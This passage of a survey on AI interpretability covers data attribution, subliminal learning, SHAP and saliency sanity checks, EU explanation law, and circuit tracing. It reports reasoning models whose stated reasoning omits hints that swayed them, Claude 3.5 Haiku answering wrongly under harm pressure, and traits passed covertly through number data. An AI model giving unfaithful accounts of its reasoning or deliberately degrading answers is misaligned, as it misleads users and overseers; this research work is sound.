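MAGIC requires training to be "smooth", meaning that a small change in the weight of an example has a predictable effect, and many standard training programs are not. Training for a few hundred steps first can fix this, but then MAGIC doesn't measure the influence of the data in those steps. Explaining each output also takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. For a single output of ResNet-9 that is 15 minutes on one GPU, which is much quicker than TRAK, but the method is impractical for thousands of outputs of a large model.

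In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to score many outputs with fewer backward passes. One pass can measure a weighted mixture of many outputs, and they reconstructed the individual scores from a limited number of mixtures. They checked the results against models retrained with part of the data removed, using 300 models for each amount removed. With 1% of the data removed and one pass for each of 500 outputs, exact scores had an LDS of 0.91 on ResNet-9 and 0.995 on a fine-tuned language model with 92 million weights. With only 100 passes, the best approximation reached 0.45 and 0.55, which was better than the alternatives they tried but only about half the LDS of the exact scores.

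### ExPLAIND

Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC give credit only to examples. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides credit among examples, training steps and parts of the model at the same time. The final output equals the untrained network's output plus the changes made by each training step. Each step's change is a sum over weights, and each weight's movement is a sum over the examples that influenced it, plus a term for weight decay. This produces a huge table of contributions, which researchers can use to add up, for example, everything that one layer learned from one class of examples during the first thousand steps.

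For three small networks (a convolutional network, a ResNet-9 and a transformer that adds modulo 113), the sums reproduced every classification the trained network made. Eichin and colleagues then applied the method to 37 public checkpoints of EuroLLM, which has 1.7 billion weights. They did not have the original batches, so they drew a new batch with the same mix of languages and simulated one training step from each checkpoint. The contributions matched the resulting change in loss with an average error below 0.01%.

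Exact contributions still don't show what would happen if an example were removed. In the toy run with the order 10, 1, 2, 3, the four steps change w by 5, −2, −0.5 and 0.25, for a total of 2.75. The 10 gets a credit of 5, yet removing it lowers the result by only 0.625, because the later steps change too. Eichin and colleagues say they did not design the method for causal explanation, and it did poorly when they tested it for that. When they removed half of the training images and retrained, its scores had an LDS of 0.06. TRAK and an older gradient method, TracIn, had 0.05 each.

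The table is more useful as a source of hypotheses that researchers can test in other ways. In the modular-addition transformer, it suggested that grokking ends with the outermost layers aligning with a computation that the middle layers have already learned. Eichin and colleagues tested this by copying the attention layer and the first linear layer from a trained network into a new, otherwise random one. The new network skipped the memorisation phase and generalised within 200 steps, while the original had taken almost 2,000. This result is good evidence for their account, and it doesn't depend on the scores.

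### How large a model can researchers check?

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. They searched only part of the training data, for a few outputs, and judged the results mostly by reading them. Many later studies have used smaller models, partly because the hard part is checking whether the influence scores are right.

As of late 2026, Gemma-2B seems to be the largest model for which researchers have tested an attribution method by retraining on random subsets of the data and found it accurate. That test covered fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker for pretraining, where a language model learns most of what it knows.

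Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 160 billion training tokens of a model with 8 billion weights. Retraining the model would have taken too much compute, so they trained the finished model for one more step on a text picked by their method, TrackStar, and measured whether the correct answer became more likely. TrackStar's texts raised the probability more than those picked by rival methods. But BM25, an old word-matching search method, was better at finding texts that state the fact in question. The test is only a partial substitute for retraining, because adding a text at the end of training differs from removing it from the middle.

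A method that does well in a small test can fail on a much larger dataset. Chang and colleagues tested how well TRAK traces facts to sentences, using a measure that equals 1 when a correct sentence always ranks first. TRAK scored 0.401 with about 300 candidate sentences and 0.001 with 19.6 million. Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a somewhat better result with EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. Documents that support a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in 30% to 55% of cases.

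Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models from scratch, using models the size of the original GPT-2 and up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a particular fact, and trained a second model on the rest. On average, the full model's influence scores pointed to the removed sentences for test items that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. The ten top-ranked sentences for each test item were less reliable. Up to 86% of them had the right property for one grammatical pattern ("there are few cars" but not "there are all cars"), compared with at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and 35% for facts.

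Some of these misses may not be errors. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences from the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names. Removing the sentences that support a fact only lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the models may have got many answers right from general associations with the names. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* trained 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, and found that high-scoring sentences without the target pattern mattered more than random ones.

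Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided the problem of general associations by inventing facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on documents about made-up functions and rules, so the model could have learned the answers only from those documents. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. The share EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%.

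They traced much of the failure to the way the scores treat individual tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over all the tokens dilutes their effect on the score. The usual loss makes this worse by shrinking the gradient for tokens the model has learned to predict confidently, which are often the ones that matter. If the model gives a token the probability p, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so 99% confidence cuts it to a hundredth. Dropping this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

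This is a large improvement in finding documents, but finding them is different from predicting what would happen without them. When 50 documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them may well change nothing, so a low score for each would correctly reflect the effect of removing it. Yu and colleagues also tested the change to the loss by retraining on a separate set of facts, and in that test it improved every method they tried.

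### Subliminal learning

Reading the responsible examples may not reveal why they produced a behaviour. Subliminal learning is the hardest case. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction or the word "cat", but it often chose cats when asked for its favourite animal. They found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 family models and Qwen2.5-7B.

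Training a student model to imitate a teacher on one task can change its behaviour on others, because a network uses the same weights for many things. Suppose a network has one weight, w = 1, and two outputs, a number output of 2w and a cat output of 3w. The teacher has w = 1.1, so its outputs are 2.2 and 3.3. A student that starts at w = 1 and is trained only to match the 2.2 will also end up at w = 1.1, and its cat output will rise to 3.3. If the student were a different network, with a cat output of −3w, the same training would reduce its preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for small training steps, which is that if the student and the teacher start from the same weights, imitating the teacher on any data tends to pull the student towards the teacher in other respects too.

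If the teacher's trait comes only from an instruction in its prompt, the teacher and student have the same weights, and the student has to change its weights to imitate the effect of a prompt it cannot see. Zur and colleagues (2025) suggest that tokens are entangled, so that making certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the trait is passed on through the relatively few tokens where the teacher's prediction differs from the student's, and that leaving these tokens out of the training signal stops the transfer.

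*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tests whether the order of the numbers matters. The researchers drew numbers independently, with the frequencies the teacher had used, and trained small Pythia models on them. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained. When they kept the overall shape of the distribution but swapped which numbers were common, the effect fell to about the level of the control in five of six comparisons. So the teacher passes on the trait largely through how often it chooses each number.

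The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank of the LoRA add-on, which determines how many numbers it can train. Without any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figures were:

| LoRA rank | Answers that name the wolf |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
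| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

Training all the weights instead of an add-on eliminated the effect. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing text that states the model's identity. At rank 32, leaving out the prompt from the student's training cut the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%.

Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA may be right for these open models, but it is too strong as a general claim. Cloud and colleagues' proof does not assume LoRA. OpenAI also does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT results depend on LoRA.

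Other replications have had mixed results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. The two models also don't strictly need to share a starting point. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model was trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favoured cats. It went from naming cats in none of 1,000 answers to naming them in a few percent, while a Qwen student trained on the same data reached 57% to 80%. Draganov and colleagues (2026) found that traits can also pass between model families through ordinary text, and Shah and colleagues (2026) found that traits pass to a different model more readily through text than through numbers.

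Filtering the data more strictly may not help. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) forced almost all the numbers to follow a fixed schedule, so that two teachers with opposite preferences could differ only in details such as commas, spacing and when to stop. The teachers' answers matched character for character in 92% to 93% of cases. The students still differed according to which teacher they had, although the effect was reversed for the main pair of traits, raven and snail.

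Researchers can still show that the data caused the trait by training other students on numbers from a teacher with no preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the internal representations of images in students of teachers with a trait shifted towards that trait by 5.44% on average, while the shift in control students was close to zero. But this comparison only shows that the dataset as a whole caused the trait. If the trait lies in the frequencies of thousands of numbers, no single list is responsible for much of it, and even a perfect attribution method would return a long ranking of lists with tiny scores and no visible connection to cats.

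Gradients may reveal traits in training data that a reader would miss. Hadley and Gultepe (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, 2026) gave teacher models a trait by adding a steering vector, a direction much like a persona vector, to their internal activity. The gradients of the data these models generated correlated with that vector, even though the text showed no sign of the trait. An auditor could in principle use this correlation to screen data before training but, as with persona vectors, only for a trait she already suspects.

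## What can an explanation of a single decision establish?

Someone whose loan application was rejected by a bank's model wants to know what in her application counted against her and whether changing it would help. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining one output of a finished model is useful for purposes such as legal compliance. They consider it scientifically limited because it covers only one set of weights, whereas an account of the training process applies to any model the process produces. The applicant has little use for an account of training, because her question is about the one set of weights that produced her rejection.

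The most common explanations of single decisions are feature attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. "Feature" here means an input such as income or a pixel, not a pattern in the network's internal activity.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to machine learning under the name SHAP, treating the model's inputs as the players and its output as the winnings.

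We start from a baseline, an input that stands for knowing nothing about the applicant, and switch in her real values one at a time. Each value gets credit for the change in the output when it goes in. That change can depend on which values are already there, so we average over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out input i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

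Suppose a bank looks at two things, a steady income and a clean credit record, and our applicant has both. The baseline is an applicant with neither. Consider two possible rules, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection:

| Values switched in | Approve if both hold | Approve if either holds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 1 |
| Record only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the first rule, the value added second gets all the credit, and under the second rule, the value added first does. Each value comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so each scores ½ under both rules. But if the applicant lost her job, she would lose the loan only under the first rule.

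The scores also depend on the baseline. If we compare her with someone who has a steady income but a bad record, her income scores 0 because it is the same in both cases. Her record scores 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. These scores do separate the rules, because the comparison now measures what her record adds, given her income.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive type that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the baseline output and the actual output. A missing input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its score must not fall.

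This theorem determines how to divide the credit only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. Suppose a model approves every applicant from the north of a town and none from the south. Half the applicants live in the north, and they are exactly the applicants who were born in the country. The model receives the place of birth but doesn't use it. For an applicant from the north, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide. One version of SHAP fills in a missing value at random, and it gives the whole 0.5 to the address. Another fills in what the known values imply. Since the place of birth reveals the address, this version gives 0.25 to each. An auditor could use the first version to find out which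 inputs the model uses and the second to notice that address and birthplace are correlated, but confusing the two would lead to serious mistakes. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, yet several of their faster approximations assume that the inputs are independent, which amounts to the first.

The approximations are necessary because the number of subsets doubles with each input. Twenty inputs already have more than a million.

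### LIME and gradients

LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of an input and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the scores. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME would produce Shapley values with one particular set of weights, but LIME's designers chose the weights by rule of thumb.

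The simplest gradient method measures how the output changes with the input, using the same calculus that training uses to measure how the loss changes with the weights. It is quick, but it describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. A more elaborate version, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input, so that the scores account for the whole difference in output between the two.

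The gradient can disagree with integrated gradients and the Shapley value without any of them being wrong. For example, a model's output might equal its input x up to x = 1 and stay at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, the gradient is 0 because a small change in x has no effect on the output. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients and the Shapley value are both 1 because raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

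### Tests with randomised networks

Researchers usually display attributions for images as a saliency map, a picture in which the important pixels stand out. A map looks convincing when it highlights the bird in an image that the network classifies as "bird". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector can produce a similar picture without using any information about the network.

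"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" introduced two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time while the others stay as trained. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it has to memorise them and does no better than chance on new images. A saliency map that explains what the original network learned should change a great deal in both tests.

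The plain gradient and GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers the team randomised. With integrated gradients, the bird's outline was still visible after randomisation, but so many scores had changed sign that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to around zero. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the randomised network's map for a real explanation.

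Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of the failures could come from the images. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only thing in the picture, so an untrained network may well respond to the same pixels as a trained one. They built tasks in which the right map was known and an untrained network would not be expected to produce it. In one, each picture combined an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the relevant object when the network was trained on the task, and both objects when it was not.

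Their evidence is mostly example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on the model. It also gives less reason to trust a method for passing the test, since both methods they examined passed on the new tasks. Randomisation can reveal that a map has nothing to do with the network, but a method that passes may still give wrong answers about the network. Researchers have since used randomisation tests on sparse autoencoders.

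### An impossibility theorem

People often take a positive score to mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the input makes no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

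A model with one input shows why neither reading is safe. Suppose it rates the benefit of a drug at dose x as x(3 − x), and the baseline is a dose of 0. The score has to account for the whole difference from the baseline, so it equals the rating itself:

| Dose | Score | Effect of a slightly higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Benefit rises |
| 2 | 2 | Benefit falls |
| 3 | 0 | Benefit falls faster |

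Bilodeau and colleagues proved a result for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to an input nearby, for example "it rises" and "it falls". She may use any rule she likes, as long as it relies only on the scores. The theorem then gives

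specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model on which her rule does worst. Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives ½ for both, so using the scores is not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in a given way inside that neighbourhood and differently outside it, as neural networks can. We can then change a score without changing the behaviour the user cares about. For example, if we alter the drug model only near dose 0, so that its rating there is 5 instead of 0, the score at dose 2 drops from 2 to −3, even though the model behaves the same as before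 near dose 2.

The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It does not apply to linear models, which the common methods describe correctly, or to the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes. It also concerns only the worst case, so attribution methods could in principle do better on real networks.

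Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested how well the scores predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. I think these results are a stronger reason for caution than the theorem, because they come from ordinary networks.

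They also describe a method that does work, which is to change the input many times and observe the output. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels where a watermark might be. The test never raises a false alarm and catches over 90% of the models that are sensitive, provided the output can't change too steeply. Running a small credit model that many times takes very little computation, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs the user wants to vary together.

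### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their job. Almost all used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted for the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

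The team then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001. Some pairs agreed consistently, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure nearly the same thing.

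We should expect much of this disagreement, because the methods compute different quantities. How people dealt with it is more worrying. When the team showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

The choice of model is a second source of disagreement. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a linear regression and a random forest to predict diabetes. The two models gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, but even then their SHAP scores could differ. On breast cancer data, the SHAP scores for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same classifier trained on random labels.

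### Attributions as statistics

Bordt, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg, who all worked on that study, later made a more constructive proposal. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues that an attribution is a statistic. A SHAP score compresses the behaviour of a complicated function, much as a mean compresses a table of incomes into one number. People ask what they can learn from a mean, knowing that one billionaire can distort it, rather than whether it is the true explanation of the incomes.

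On this view, a statistic is useful when it has an interpretation, meaning a clear link to a question someone wants answered. A counterfactual explanation has one, since it states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, "you would have received the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher" answers one question about one applicant.

This is only a partial defence of feature attribution. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg think most attribution methods lack an interpretation, because they are all presented as measures of "importance" but give different results. Some of them do answer a narrower question. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, and a Shapley value with a fixed baseline measures an input's average contribution, over all orders of adding the inputs, to the difference from that baseline. The second is precise, but it is rarely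 what a loan applicant wants to know. For a question such as whether a model treats two groups equally, the three researchers recommend measuring that directly with a fairness statistic.

### When the explainer has something to lose

A developer looking for a bug and a bank defending a refusal may use the same software, but they choose its settings for different reasons. Bordt, Finck and colleagues call the first context cooperative and the second adversarial. In an adversarial context, the party providing the explanation wants the decision to be hard to contest.

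A bank that would rather attribute a decision to income than to postcode could do so without lying, because it can choose the attribution method, its settings, the model and the reference data that serve as the baseline. It could try a few combinations and keep the explanation that suits it best. In one toy example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everyone moved nearly all of the attribution from one input to the other.

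Counterfactual explanations also leave room for choice. In a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs, researchers found more than 100 for each individual. Even if all of them are true, a bank can pick one that draws attention away from an embarrassing input.

An outside examiner might catch this, but only with permission to run the model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues point out that an examiner with this access no longer needs the bank's explanations and should test the model directly. That argument is persuasive for regulators but helps the applicant less, because she normally has no access and depends on what the bank tells her. For her, a counterfactual still has one advantage over a list of scores, because it is a definite claim. If she comes back with the extra €10,000 and the same model still refuses her, she knows the explanation was wrong.

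### Models that explain themselves in words

Users can ask a language model for its reasons, and reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The text is easy to read and needs no baseline. But Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), who argue for models with built-in explanations in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, warn that it may give a plausible reason that has no connection to the computation behind the answer.

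Researchers test this by asking a model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions it. If the hint changes 40 out of 100 answers and the model mentions it in 10 of those 40, the acknowledgement rate is 25%.

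That is the rate that Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). For DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, it was 39%. Reasoning models may still be an improvement on earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that, for several types of cue, they mention the cue significantly more often than non-reasoning models, which can also write out their reasoning when asked.

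Such rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (2026) used three other language models to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the tested model used it as a reason for its answer. A chain of thought that mentioned the hint only to dismiss it did not count.

Where researchers look also makes a big difference. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed an open-weight reasoning model, and searched both the chain of thought and the final answer for references to the hint:

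| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain of thought mentions it** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Chain of thought omits it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only a third. A keyword search is a more lenient test than checking whether the model relied on the hint, so the 88% probably overstates faithfulness. That leniency is less likely to explain the gap between the two rates. Users of many products see only the final answer, so they would usually not learn about the hint even when the model had mentioned it in its chain of thought.

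It is therefore unclear whether the newest models are getting better or worse at this. Showing a trend would require testing successive generations of a developer's models with the same questions, hints and scoring, but these studies used different ones. There is some evidence that training can help. *CRoS* (2026) describes a reward meant to tie a model's answer more closely to its written reasoning. In one example, a model trained this way worked out the correct answer, noted that some planted metadata suggested another, and then gave the wrong one. Its explanation was more honest than the other models' explanations, but its answer was no better. The evidence on hints consists of selected examples, so it does not show how often the method works.

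Even a perfect acknowledgement rate would cover only the influences that researchers thought to plant. A model's explanations could always mention the user's opinion but omit the influence of the applicant's name. To detect that influence, someone has to change the name and run the model again.

### What the law asks for

Some legal duties to explain require information about a system before it decides anything, and others require an explanation of a decision after it has been made. Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) impose the first kind. An organisation that collects personal data for automated decisions must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 uses the same words, but people can invoke it at any time, including after a decision.

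In 2022, Bordt, Finck and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR. The phrase "to obtain an explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding in the way an article is. They expected the Court of Justice of the European Union would eventually have to decide what the regulation requires.

It did much of this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The Court held that Article 15 entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that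 it might be enough to tell her how far changes to her personal data would have led to a different result. If the agency wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to show the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone, that person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include most of those used for credit scoring and many used in hiring and education. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, this right also applies when an employee makes the final decision. It exists only where other EU law does not already provide it.

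When the Act became law in 2024, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would postpone the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. Whether someone can use the right today therefore depends on the final form of that change, and anyone planning to rely on it would need to check the current text of the Act.

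Different methods suit different parts of these duties. An organisation can use its records of who saw the output and what they did with it to describe a system's role in a decision, without examining the model. The general information that people receive in advance can cover which data the model uses, what it predicts and how often it is wrong.

Following the Court's suggestion about different data requires a counterfactual, and the reliable way to get one is to change the data and run the model again. Shapley values are a poor substitute. Under either of the bank's two rules, the applicant would have learned that her income and her record each counted for half, but not what would happen if she lost one of them. A language model's account of its own reasoning is also a poor substitute unless someone has checked it with the same kind of test, because the Court asked for the principles actually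 applied.

Running the model again does not stop the bank from choosing a convenient counterfactual. The bank would have less freedom to do this if the applicant could choose the change herself, for instance by asking what the decision would have been with a different postcode. This requires no new technique, and a model with a few dozen inputs would produce the answer in less than a second. A true answer would still tell her only how the model responds to her postcode. No explanation of the model can settle whether a bank should use postcodes, because that is a question about justification.

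## How far can the inner workings of a finished model be described?

Mechanistic interpretability aims to describe the steps a model takes from an input to a decision. Changing the input and running the model again shows what the decision depends on, but not those steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's modern form to researchers who inspected neurons one at a time. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image network detected edges and that deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Others soon found neurons in language models that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

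Today's methods go further, and an odd behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, is a good test case for them. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129). They call this harm pressure.

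A coin toss would score 50%, and a model that worked out the right answer and always gave the other one would score close to 0. So the outputs alone can't show whether Haiku lost the right answer partway through its computation, or kept it but gave the other one on about half of the questions.

### Sparse autoencoders

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation. Each number comes from one neuron, and many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and only a few are active at a time.

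A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and each entry of z is the strength of that feature. The function f sets many of the entries to zero. Training adjusts both W matrices and both b lists to minimise the average of

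‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size.

Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6 on the first two directions, or with a strength of 2 on the third alone. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for using the first two directions and 0.20 for using the third, so training favours the third.

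Real autoencoders are far bigger. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers usually give another language model the texts on which each feature is most active and have it describe the feature. Researchers can then use the labeled features to describe the model's activity, but not yet to explain how one feature affects another.

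### Tracing the harm-pressure circuit

To trace a circuit, researchers identify which features affect which others as the model produces its output, then change some of them to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Goel and colleagues took their features from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and which other researchers have used to compare checkpoints. They found that the important step in harm pressure happens in the attention heads.

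An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying the matching entries of two lists of numbers, a "query" from the current token and a "key" from the earlier one, and adding up the products. The higher the score, the more information the head copies from that token. Researchers can split both lists into features. The score is then a sum over pairs of features, so they can see which pairs raise or lower it.

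Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query has a feature for finding the right answer, which matches a feature in the right option's key and adds 4 to that option's score. Under harm pressure, the query also has a refusal feature and the key has a harm feature, and this pair subtracts 5. The right option then scores −1. If the wrong option scores 1, the right one gets e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹), or 12% of the attention, because heads convert scores into shares with the exponential function. Without the refusal feature, the right option would score 4 and get 95%.

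Goel and colleagues found one such interaction, in which harm-detecting features on the key side combined with refusal features on the query side to lower attention to the correct answer. They traced the query-side effect to a single refusal feature. Pushing Haiku's activity away from that feature, a technique called steering, brought accuracy back up to 93%.

This is good evidence that the refusal feature controls the behaviour, and it suggests that the right answer often fails to reach the output. But the account is incomplete. About 7% of the answers stayed wrong, and steering, like ablation, can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and it covers only one model and one kind of question.

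### The Jacobian lens

A lens is a quicker tool that converts the activations at a middle layer directly into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each number later in the network changes when each number at the chosen layer changes slightly. Researchers compute this table at many positions in text and average the results to get a fixed linear map for that layer. Applying the map to a new activation gives the words that the activation tends to favour.

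A single noisy position can distort the plain average. Suppose that at three positions, raising some number in the middle of the model raises the score of "poison" at rates of 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8. The average is 2. If a fourth, noisy position has a rate of −30, the average drops to −6, and the lens gets the sign wrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey therefore group similar activations, compute a separate table for each group and learn how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, the improved lens revealed intermediate results in the model's reasoning more reliably.

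Someone studying harm pressure could use a lens to check whether the correct letter appears in Haiku's middle layers when its final answer is wrong. But a lens produces a list of words and doesn't show how the model uses them. It also applies the same linear map in every context, although the network is not linear.

### Models that describe activations

Some newer tools produce whole sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, needs no questions. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

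1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

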